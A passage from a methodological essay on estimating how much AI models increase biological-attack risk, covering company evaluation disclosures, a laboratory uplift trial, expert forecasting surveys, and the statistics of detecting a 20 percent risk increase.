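Developers can't wait eight weeks for a laboratory trial of every release, so they rely on exams and short written exercises. In June 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined what eight companies had disclosed about such tests to see whether they measured the risk of amateurs developing biological weapons. It concluded that the tests provided no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to do this, but couldn't rule it out.

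Exams made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert level on most of the public exams. Epoch AI argues that low scores are good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that high scores are ambiguous because exams almost always leave out the complications of real work. Companies therefore learn less from these exams as models improve.

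Anthropic's written trial for Claude Opus 4 is an example of the sparse disclosure that Epoch AI complained about. The threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the control group's score of 25 percent, or 125 percent. If the maximum score was 100 percent, no model could cross that threshold. Epoch AI allows that the scale might go higher, but Anthropic had published neither the range nor the marking scheme. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but revealing the maximum score seems unlikely to.

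Epoch AI also points out that companies have an incentive to test less thoroughly or report less than they know, because finding that a model is dangerous brings extra safeguards and inconvenience. As far as Epoch AI could tell, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological evaluations. Epoch AI suggests putting more trust in outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, though they often don't get access to a model before its release.

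Sceptics are most concerned with the physical bottlenecks that these tests miss. They say that laboratory work depends on skills people learn only through hands-on practice, and that an attacker needs facilities that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI replies that virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities. It also worries that requiring physical trials before taking the risk seriously may be too strict a standard, and it thinks Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards without them.

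The Active Site trial has since provided some of the missing evidence about skill, and it partly supports each side. More than half of the beginners without a model learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole core sequence. The trial provides no evidence about facilities because participants were given them.

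### Combining the stages

A model that helps with only one stage of an attack can still cause a large percentage increase in the chance that the attack succeeds. Suppose an attack requires three stages, and a person who reaches each stage has a 50 percent chance of completing the first, 20 percent the second and 10 percent the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent. A model that doubles the chance at the second stage, from 20 to 40 percent, doubles the total to 2 percent.

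If the third stage were a hundred times harder, with a 0.1 percent chance of success, the total would be 0.01 percent without the model and 0.02 percent with it. The absolute increase would fall from 1 percentage point to 0.01, but the relative increase would still be 100 percent. The benefit disappears only if the third stage stops everyone, because the total is then zero with or without the model. Small chances are hard to tell apart from zero in a trial. If none of 76 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, by the rule of three.

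More generally, if the model multiplies the chance at the first stage by r₁, at the second by r₂ and so on, then it multiplies the chance of completing all of them by:

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Modest gains at several stages can multiply into a large overall gain. If a model multiplied success by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task, at each of three stages, it would multiply overall success by 2.9. Applying the ends of their range to all three stages gives anything from 0.4 to 18. The upper figure is impossible for the sequence they tested, because more than half of the control group already succeeded at growing cells and no stage's success rate can exceed 100 percent. The trial's results don't support the 2.9 figure, since the observed ratio for the core sequence was 0.79 and the fitted estimate was 1.32. But with only nine completions in total, they don't rule out large effects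 either.

The formula also assumes that people who pass a stage only because of the model are as likely to pass later stages as people who pass it unaided. Suppose that 50 of 100 people can pass the first stage unaided, and that only ten people, all among those 50, have the skill for the second. A model that gets everyone through the first stage doubles its pass rate, so simple multiplication would predict that twice as many people finish. But ten people finish with or without the model, because the 50 it helped all fail the second stage. If the model also helped those 50 with the second stage, its effect could be larger than one would expect from testing either stage alone on people who already had the skill.

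Analysts must also judge how many stages to multiply together. Laboratory trials don't measure whether a model helps someone obtain materials, avoid detection or stick with the project for years. An analyst who leaves those stages out is assuming that the model makes no difference to them.

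## Asking experts and forecasters for the increase

An analyst can ask specialists to estimate each input that trials leave out, or to estimate the whole increase at once. To get the whole increase, the analyst asks how likely a defined catastrophe is in a given year, and how likely it would be if a language model had passed a defined test. The second answer is a conditional forecast, and comparing it with the first gives the relative increase. Collecting such judgements through a fixed procedure is called expert elicitation.

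### A fivefold rise

The 0.3 percent baseline quoted earlier comes from a survey that used this method. According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute ran it between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the 46 experts and 22 generalists who took part. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Of the experts, 78 percent had doctorates and 59 percent claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions.

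The experts and forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained a particular ability. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test in the first quarter of 2026. They also answered questions in which models had enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task, with or without new safeguards.

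| What respondents assumed | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Increase over 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | |
| A model matches the best team on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 400% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to do the virology | 1.25% | 317% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on suppliers | 0.4% | 33% |

The median in the second row is higher than the one in the third, which is odd because a good exam result is only indirect evidence that a model can help people, while in the third row the model has already helped half of them succeed. Perhaps respondents thought that a model able to match top virologists would help skilled attackers too, or perhaps the medians are too imprecise for the difference to mean anything.

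The Forecasting Research Institute describes the generalists' results as similar. That is a little surprising, because superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks generally gave lower biological risks than the biorisk experts did. But "expert" meant something different in that tournament, which had only 14 biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

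The error bars on the institute's chart show the uncertainty about the median, not how much the experts disagreed. A later survey by the institute gives an idea of the disagreement, though it had different participants and asked a slightly broader question. Its median was also 0.3 percent, but Parry and colleagues report that a quarter of respondents answered 0.005 percent or less and a quarter answered 1 percent or more. Those two answers differ by a factor of 200, so a fivefold rise in the median looks rather small by comparison.

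### The test that models passed five years early

Most respondents expected models to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, SecureBio announced that OpenAI's o3 could already match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

TIME combined the two results under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". Its reasoning seems to be that the experts put the risk at 1.5 percent if a model passed the test, and a model had passed it. But those who expected no model to pass until after 2030 presumably thought the test was so hard that only a very capable AI could pass it. After learning that a 2025 model could, they might reasonably have concluded that passing was a weaker sign of danger than they had supposed.

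The later survey suggests that many people did think this way, or at least that they didn't raise their estimates fivefold. Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, so the 77 respondents gave their median of 0.3 percent at least four months after SecureBio's announcement. If anything, the broader question should have made their answer higher. This isn't a clean test of the 1.5 percent forecast, because some respondents may not have heard about o3 and others may have counted on safeguards that companies had added by then. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again, which would be a much better test.

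### Forecasting a laboratory trial

Checking whether 0.3 percent was right would take centuries, but forecasters can also predict results that will be known within months. The later survey asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core sequence in Active Site's laboratory trial.

| Median prediction | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
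|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues say this may mean forecasting skill matters more than specialist knowledge, but they draw no firm conclusion from one noisy result. None of their four comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

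The ranking also depends on the quantity being predicted. The virologists' medians imply a ratio closer to the true one than the superforecasters' medians do, and risk models use the ratio. The virologists badly overestimated how easily novices would learn the work, but they expected models to make a smaller relative difference than the superforecasters did.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The respondents reduced their estimates of what novices could do in the laboratory by much more, which makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk.

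The respondents who best predicted the trial's results did not have a very different view of the danger from the rest. The 15 most accurate, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, started with a median risk estimate of 0.18 percent and ended at 0.10 percent. The middle half of their original answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, so being able to predict how well beginners will grow cells evidently doesn't settle other questions that affect the risk, such as how many people want to start an epidemic.

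Respondents also said how their forecasts would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25 percent of the people with a model succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without one, the median forecast of the risk would be 0.7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent.

These answers fit the dilution rule surprisingly well. A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent is a relative increase of 133 percent. If the model multiplies the risk from novices by five and affects nobody else, then s × (5 − 1) = 1.33, where s is the novices' share of the baseline risk, so s is about 33 percent. A success rate of 50 percent instead of 5 percent is a tenfold improvement, and the same calculation gives s × 9 = 3.33, so s is about 37 percent. As a group, the respondents answered as if novices accounted for about a third of the risk, though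 they may not have reasoned this way.

On that reading, models would need to raise novices' success rate only from 5 to 8 percent, a factor of 1.6, to increase overall risk by 20 percent. Active Site's trial was far too small to detect such a change. The respondents' median prediction was that 7 percent of the people with models would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

### Two groups with the same evidence

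Experts can also disagree about what a test result means, even when they have the same information. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) show how this happens with a small exercise on cyberattacks in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts about one step of an attack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25 percent chance of success without a language model.

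The researchers then presented five exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise was the hardest its model could solve. They wrote down an estimate and a reason, discussed them with the other experts in their own group, and revised the estimate, all within 15 minutes.

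They put the chance at 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest problems. Murray and colleagues call the first change an uplift of "5-10%", meaning percentage points. The relative increase is 20 to 40 percent for the models of the time and 60 to 160 percent for the more capable model. If every other step stayed the same, the chance that an attempted attack succeeds would grow by the same proportions.

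Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. Group A thought that many criminals lacked technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises were much tidier than a real attack, and that few criminals would know how to use a model effectively. Biologists have a similar disagreement about how well exams reflect laboratory work.

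Discussion brought people within each group closer to agreement, but the groups settled on different explanations. A reader who saw only Group B's answers might have taken its agreement as a sign that the question was fairly well understood. In the institute's later survey, the range of risk forecasts also narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial result and each other's answers. The trial gave them a good reason to agree more about novices in laboratories, but it contained no information about how many people attempt attacks. Some of the narrowing may have come from respondents simply moving towards the group.

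Only seven experts answered every question in the exercise, and the researchers removed responses from two people who had misunderstood it. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each problem because the problems came in order of difficulty. They also asked how strong the victim's defences were and how much time the criminals had, and different answers could have changed the probabilities a great deal.

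Still, Murray and colleagues draw a useful lesson from it, which is that the greatest uncertainty may come from not knowing which tests matter in the real world, rather than from a lack of tests. A trial with people doing realistic work might have settled the argument between the groups, but more exercises of the same kind would not have.

### When the median rises more than most people's estimates

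The fivefold increase in the institute's survey is the ratio of two medians, which can differ greatly from the increase a typical respondent expects, because the respondent who gives the median for one estimate may not give the median for the other. In this invented example, five experts' answers have the same medians as the real survey.

| Expert | Risk now | Risk if a model passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
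| A | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2 |
| B | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| C | 0.3% | 0.36% | 1.2 |
| D | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| E | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

The experts' median risk estimate rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, an increase of 400 percent. But three of the five experts expect an increase of only 20 percent, so that is the median individual increase. The mean risk estimate rises from 0.78 to 1.22 percent, an increase of 55 percent.

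Comparing medians can also hide an increase. If one expert's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, a second's stays at 0.3 percent and a third's rises from 1 to 3 percent, the median stays at 0.3 percent even though two of the three expect the risk to triple. Researchers should therefore calculate the ratio between each person's two estimates and publish the full range of ratios alongside the medians.

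### A test result is also news about the world

A conditional forecast describes what someone would expect after learning that a model had passed a test. This is different from the effect of releasing that model, because the forecaster would also use the result to revise their expectations about other models, other companies and the general pace of progress.

Suppose fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. If progress is fast, many companies offer capable models and the yearly risk is 0.5 percent. If it is slow, the risk is 0.1 percent. The forecast before Model X is tested is therefore 0.3 percent. The model has an 80 percent chance of passing if progress is fast and a 20 percent chance if it is slow, but releasing it doesn't change the risk, because attackers can do just as well with other models.

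If Model X passes, the chance that progress is fast rises to 80 percent, and the forecast becomes:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.42%

The forecast has risen by 40 percent, although Model X adds nothing. If its developer withheld it, the risk would still be 0.42 percent.

This matters for the institute's survey because most respondents expected a model to pass the troubleshooting test only after 2030. To imagine a pass in early 2026, they had to assume that AI was years ahead of their expectations and would progress for two more years before the possible epidemic in 2028. Their 1.5 percent estimate covers everything they expected to happen in that world, not just one company's release.

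The 0.3 percent isn't the risk in a world without the capability either. It is an overall forecast that already allows for the chance of a pass. For example, someone who gives a pass a 10 percent chance, and puts the risk at 1.5 percent with a pass and 0.3 percent overall, must put the risk without a pass at about 0.17 percent:

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

For this person, the risk with a pass is nine times the risk without one, not five times. Anyone who thinks a pass is more than 20 percent likely can't consistently hold those two forecasts, because 20 percent of 1.5 is already 0.3.

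### What the safeguard forecasts mean

The institute also asked people to estimate the risk if frontier models had to be proprietary, companies had protected them against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), and major economies required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. In the scenario where half of non-experts could do the virology, the median forecast fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent with these safeguards. They would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the models had added, or about nine tenths. The forecast also fell close to the baseline in the milder scenario, where models had helped 10 percent of non-experts.

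This is encouraging, but with screening in place the models could still add more than a third to the risk, because screening would also stop some attackers who never use a model. If screening alone would cut the risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, the models would double that lower risk to 0.4 percent. To separate the effect of screening from that of the models, the researchers would need a forecast for a world with screening but without the models' new abilities.

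No developer could introduce the whole package alone, so the 0.4 percent is not an estimate of the risk from one company's model with its safeguards. Governments that passed such laws would probably also be more careful about biosecurity in other ways, and respondents may have included some of that extra care in their forecasts.

### Telling 0.30 percent from 0.36 percent

People have little practice with probabilities this small. A yearly risk of 0.30 percent means 30 attacks in 10,000 years, and 0.36 percent means 36. Someone who thinks in round numbers, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 percent, can't express this 20 percent increase. If they round 0.36 to 0.3, the increase disappears, and if they choose 0.5, it becomes 67 percent.

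The wording of the question can matter far more than rounding. Members of the public gave estimates of tiny risks roughly a million times lower when asked for odds (one in so many) than when asked for a percentage, according to a finding debated in the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the institute's 2022 tournament. An employee of the institute argued that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. A sceptic agreed, but said that even a much smaller effect, such as a factor of a thousand, would make a massive difference. The employee also acknowledged that there was very little research on forecasting low probabilities, and mentioned a project to change that.

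Some of these errors cancel out in a percentage increase. If a person overstates both risks tenfold, the ratio is still correct. But suppose someone believes that the risk would rise from 0.01 to 0.05 percent, and adds 0.1 percentage points to both answers because such small numbers feel reckless. They report a rise from 0.11 to 0.15 percent, which is an increase of 36 percent instead of 400 percent.

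A better question would avoid at least some of these problems. It might read:

> Imagine that a coin toss decides whether the developer releases Model X, with its safeguards in place, on 1 January 2027. Other companies' models are whatever you expect them to be. Out of 100,000 years like 2027, in how many would someone begin a deliberate attack that kills more than 100,000 people within three years (a) if the developer releases Model X, and (b) if it does not?

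The coin toss matters because respondents can't infer anything about the rest of the industry from its result. Asking for a number of years lets people write 300 and 360 instead of decimals, and asking each person for both answers lets the researchers calculate a ratio for each person. None of these choices helps if the respondent has no idea what the numbers are.

### Are the numbers better than nothing?

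The argument for asking experts is that no other method covers every step from a model's abilities to an epidemic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats structured expert judgement as the critical source of estimates of how much models help attackers, because there are so few past attacks to study. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons, people who work on biodefence, and experts who can interpret a model's test scores.

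Murray and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. This precedent is only partly comparable, because engineers can check many of their judgements about reactors against operating records.

Decisions about releasing a model still involve guesswork when nobody asks for numbers. A company that releases a model because the added risk seems acceptable has judged the size of that risk, even if nobody has written the judgement down. Writing a forecast down at least lets other people see when it is wrong. If the institute's respondents had not given dates, we would not know that they misjudged the troubleshooting test by about five years.

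But their record so far is not reassuring. In one survey, most people underestimated how soon models would match experts on a test, and in the other, most overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Because these errors were in opposite directions, one can't correct for them by shifting every forecast the same way. They suggest that people find it hard to judge both the progress of models and its practical effects.

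The opposing argument is that a precise-looking median can make what may be a guess seem authoritative. "From 0.3 to 1.5 percent" sounds like a measurement, and headlines can easily quote it without mentioning the disagreement behind it. Righetti cites pairs of researchers who reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents even when they used similar models.

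Similar results from several groups may also be weaker confirmation than they seem, because people who read the same papers and attend the same workshops can share the same mistakes. Righetti's model gives a sevenfold rise on his pathway, the experts and forecasters who reviewed it gave a sixfold rise, and the institute gave a fivefold one. But the reviewers had read his analysis, and the institute helped run a survey that he drew on.

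Newer methods are designed to show more of the uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a series of questions meant to reduce overconfidence, and asks each expert for a best guess and a confidence interval. The intervals cover the expert's uncertainty about numbers within the risk model, but not the possibility that the risk model itself is wrong.

The same work also uses language models to simulate a panel of experts, which is much cheaper than assembling a real one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some workshop participants worried that nobody had validated the approach, while others were encouraged by work in which simulated experts' estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. For biological catastrophes, there are no known answers to compare with. A simulated panel that perfectly reproduced human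 experts' answers would also reproduce their errors, and when those experts disagree by a factor of 200, it is unclear which of them the panel should match.

Asking experts and forecasters is most defensible for estimating inputs that nobody can measure, such as how often people would attempt an attack, and for finding out which beliefs drive a disagreement. The institute's surveys are decent evidence that many specialists would expect a substantially higher risk if models became much more helpful to novices. They are much weaker evidence that the risk would be five times as high, and they don't estimate the effect of releasing any particular model.

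## Checking whether the estimate can show a 20 percent change

One way to test an estimate is to assume that risk has risen by 20 percent, then work out what a trial would have found. Righetti's model of lone actors suits this test because he publishes his inputs. For each group, he multiplies the number of people by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, and the rate at which such people try. The last two columns follow from his figures.

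| Group | People | Laboratory success | Practical success | Attempts per million a year | Yearly chance of an attack | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.60% | 70% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 33% | 0.03 | 0.20% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 33% | 0.01 | 0.07% | 8% |

The total is about 0.87 percent a year. Righetti assumes that one attack in five starts an epidemic, whoever carries it out, so this step doesn't affect the percentages.

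A 20 percent rise adds 0.17 percentage points. If all of it came from science graduates, their contribution would have to grow from 0.20 to 0.37 points. With attempt rates fixed, their laboratory success rate would have to rise from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent. If it all came from PhDs, their success rate would have to rise from 20 percent to about 26 percent.

These thresholds apply only if lone actors account for all of the risk. If they accounted for half of it, the threshold would be about 2.8 percent for graduates, or about 32 percent for PhDs.

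Righetti's tables describe the practical success figures as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but his text treats them as success rates. Taking the label literally when repeating the calculation would cut the PhDs' share of the risk from 70 to 36 percent. Some of his tables also give 26 percent instead of 33 for the two less-trained groups, but this only moves the graduates' threshold from 1.9 to 2.0 percent.

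### How many people the trial would need

Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, each group needs about n people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For science graduates, p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.0188 before rounding:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0184) / 0.0088² ≈ 2,900

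| Change in laboratory success | Rise in lone-actor risk | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates, from 1% to 1.9% | 20% | about 2,900 |
| Biology PhDs, from 20% to 26% | 20% | about 830 |
| Science graduates, from 1% to 11% | about 230% | about 85 |
| Biology PhDs, from 20% to 40% | 70% | about 80 |

The formula is only approximate when successes are very rare. In the third row, the expected number of successes in the control group is below one, and an exact test would need closer to 100 people per group.

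A trial the size of Active Site's could therefore detect a change that tripled the risk, or one that doubled PhDs' success, but would usually miss a 20 percent increase. The graduate trial would need 38 times as many participants, and its result would depend on roughly 29 successes in one group and 55 in the other. Recruitment alone would be a serious obstacle. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to a study of written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and ended up with 527 usable participants. The PhD trial would need 1,660 people, more than 1 percent of all such PhDs in the world by Righetti's estimate.

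If the model helped every group equally, each success rate would have to rise by only a fifth. Detecting that increase would take about 1,700 PhDs per group, or 43,000 science graduates.

A developer might instead want to show that its model raises risk by less than 20 percent. This requires the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below 1.9 percent, so a result that isn't statistically significant is not enough by itself. Even if the model had no effect, the trial would need about 2,000 graduates per group to have a good chance of meeting this requirement.

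These changes would also be too small to count under some decision rules. Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as material only if it is statistically significant and covers at least 10 percent of the scale, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. Their scales record experts' opinions of written plans, not laboratory success, but a similar rule for laboratory success rates would require a rise of at least 10 percentage points. A rise of 0.9 points among graduates or 6 points among PhDs would fall short, though either would raise the risk by 20 percent on Righetti's inputs. The rule may work well for finding large effects, and the study's negative result for biology is some evidence against a large effect, but that result can't show that the risk has risen by less than 20 percent.

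### What a trial of novices misses

Suppose a model raises PhDs' success rate from 20 to 26 percent and doesn't change anyone else's. A trial of novices, however large, would correctly find no effect, even though the risk had risen by 20 percent.

Most trials have concentrated on people with little training. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a biology degree from their biology groups, so many of their participants probably resemble the "everyone else" row, which holds 8 percent of the risk. Righetti reasonably points out that skilled people may already be able to succeed, which leaves a model less to add, whereas novices have much more room to improve. But a group that carries 70 percent of the risk can affect the total meaningfully even without a dramatic improvement.

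The PhDs' 70 percent share is a judgement that depends heavily on Righetti's assumption that PhDs are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack. If both groups tried at the same rate, the PhDs' share would fall to 19 percent, and graduates' success rate would only have to rise from 1 to 1.3 percent to raise the risk by 20 percent. Detecting that smaller change would take about 17,000 people per group.

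### How uncertain a ratio is

A trial's ratio of success rates can be very uncertain even when each rate looks fairly precise. If a of n₁ people succeed with the model and c of n₀ succeed without it, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately:

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀)

The precision of the estimate depends far more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. In Active Site's core sequence, four of 77 people succeeded with models and five of 76 without, so the standard error of the log of the ratio between the two success rates is about 0.65. The 95 percent interval for the ratio is therefore 0.22 to 2.8, close to the published 0.24 to 2.62. Each group would need more than 200 successes to narrow the interval to within 20 percent of the estimate in either direction.

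If the published interval applied to Righetti's science graduates, and nobody else's success changed, lone-actor risk would change by between −17 and +37 percent. No change and a 20 percent rise are both well inside that range. The real uncertainty is larger, because the trial's participants were mostly undergraduates and no trial has supported the assumption that PhDs gain nothing.

Anthropic's small plan-writing trial of Claude Opus 4 has the same weakness. *Primers • Claude 4* reports that each group's average score had an uncertainty of plus or minus 13 points, and that Anthropic compared the ratio between the scores, 2.53, with a limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. A 95 percent interval for the ratio includes 2.8 whether the 13 points are a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95 percent margin, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the limit.

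Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) that variable biological data, differences between settings and the role of hands-on knowledge make uplift hard to quantify. Larger samples don't remove this difficulty, because a precise ratio from one well-equipped laboratory may still not hold in another.

### Why overlapping ranges do not mean "no change"

Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly risk of a lone-actor epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the future AI systems he considers, and 0.15 to 12.75 percent with them. The ranges overlap from 0.15 to 1.4 percent, but this overlap doesn't show that the risk could easily be the same in both cases.

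Much of the uncertainty, such as how often an attack starts an epidemic, affects both figures equally and so cancels in the ratio.

Analysts usually handle such uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The example below uses five invented draws.

| Draw | Risk without the model | Multiplier | Risk with the model | Absolute increase |
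|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1.15 | 0.035% | 0.005 points |
| 2 | 0.10% | 1.25 | 0.125% | 0.025 points |
| 3 | 0.30% | 1.20 | 0.36% | 0.06 points |
| 4 | 1.00% | 1.10 | 1.10% | 0.10 points |
| 5 | 3.00% | 1.30 | 3.90% | 0.90 points |

The two columns of risks overlap almost completely, but the model raises the risk by 10 to 30 percent in every draw. Someone who saw only the two ranges and treated them as independent would compare the 3 percent risk without the model in draw 5 to the 0.035 percent risk with it in draw 1, and conclude that the model might cut the risk by 99 percent.

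There is a simple formula for how much of the uncertainty cancels. If the logarithms of the two risks each have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard deviation of:

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If the correlation between the two risks is 1, their ratio is known exactly. If it is 0.5, the ratio is as uncertain as either risk alone, and if it is 0, the ratio is about 40 percent more uncertain. An analyst should therefore calculate the ratio within each draw and publish the range of those ratios, because readers cannot work it out from the two separate ranges.

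This helps much less with estimating the absolute increase, which varies by a factor of about 200 in the invented draws because it rises and falls with the baseline.

Cancellation also can't make up for a weak trial. The multipliers in the example range only from 1.1 to 1.3, and no published trial supports a range that narrow. Uncertainty about something the model changes, such as how many more people would attempt an attack, doesn't cancel either.

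### Why the methods disagree

Several published estimates convert an improvement in novices' success into a rise in risk, so we can compare the rise in risk per unit of improvement. The last column assumes that risk rises linearly with success, which is convenient but may be wrong.

| Method | Novices' success | Yearly risk | Improvement in success that would raise risk by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
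| Righetti's inputs, changing only science graduates' laboratory success | 1% to 11% | 3.3 times as high | 88% |
| Righetti's full scenario | 1% to 11% | 0.15% to 1.05% | 33% |
| Righetti's eleven reviewers | 1% to 11% | 0.1% to 0.6% | 40% |
| The six subject experts among them | 1% to 11% | 0.2% to 0.6% | 100% |
| Parry and colleagues' survey | 5% to 25% | 0.3% to 0.7% | 60% |

The first two rows differ because Righetti assumes that a model able to help graduates this much would also double PhDs' chance of success, raise everyone else's tenfold, and double the rate at which graduates and others try. With the published inputs, the graduates' improvement alone raises the risk to 3.3 times the baseline. Adding the other changes in that order raises it to 4.0, 4.7 and 7.9 times. (His own simulation gives seven times because it combines whole ranges instead of single values.) Only about a third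 of the total increase comes directly from the graduates' improvement, which is the result a trial would measure. The other assumptions are plausible, but a trial that found exactly the improvement he describes would not confirm them.

The estimates also have different denominators. Righetti and his reviewers estimated the risk from lone actors, while Parry and colleagues asked about all human-caused epidemics, including accidents. If lone actors accounted for half of that wider risk, the improvement needed in Righetti's full scenario would double from 33 to 67 percent, close to the survey's 60 percent. The different denominators may therefore explain some of the apparent disagreement.

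Comparing medians is also a problem here. Among the six experts, the median risk tripled, but median expected deaths rose only 40 percent, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Nothing in the scenario would make epidemics much less deadly, so the difference between the two increases probably comes from comparing medians.

Other methods avoid percentages. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as a difference in yearly expected harm. It acknowledges that some of its model's assumptions are false, but argues that an analyst can make all the assumptions conservative, meaning that they err towards overstating the danger. The estimated difference is then an upper limit. The same approach can understate a percentage increase, because overstating the baseline makes the relative increase smaller.

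Even with the same formula, the result can depend on who supplies the numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tests this on a ransomware scenario by comparing the increase in total risk calculated from human experts' estimates with the increase calculated from simulated experts' estimates. This check is worth copying, although the paper describes its results as illustrative, not a forecast.

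### A checklist for a published percentage

1. What is rising? The claim should give the harm floor, the period and the actors, and say whether it concerns probability or deaths. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of harm. A ratio of test scores belongs with the former, even when it looks like a percentage increase in risk.

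2. What is the comparison world? A reader should be able to tell which other models people could use and whether the safeguards were on. If the author calculated the baseline and the increase for different worlds, dividing one by the other gives a meaningless percentage.

3. How much of the baseline does each group carry? It is worth recalculating the result with a different split, as in the example where the PhDs' share fell from 70 to 19 percent.

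4. What is the range of the ratio itself? Two separate ranges for the risk before and after are not enough. If the range for the increase runs from below zero to well above 20 percent, the estimate can't show that a 20 percent threshold has or hasn't been crossed.

5. Which assumption moves the answer most? The author should vary the inputs singly and in pairs. In Righetti's model, raising only graduates' laboratory success to 10 percent keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one per million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both takes the figure above 100,000, which someone testing one input at a time would miss.

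6. Who reviewed the estimate, and what could they see? Righetti paid his reviewers, advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts and gave them his reasoning. Outside reviewers of company claims often see less. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assesses Anthropic's conclusion about novel chemical and biological weapons from public evidence alone. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that evaluators' access varies between developers and that companies often decide the scope of the testing themselves. A reviewer who could check the arithmetic but not the trial data or the group weights has checked the easiest part.

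## Deciding without a defensible percentage

Companies have to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, without waiting for a trial of several thousand people. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable. The terms, quoted by Raman and colleagues, let a company base its threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their frameworks around capabilities.

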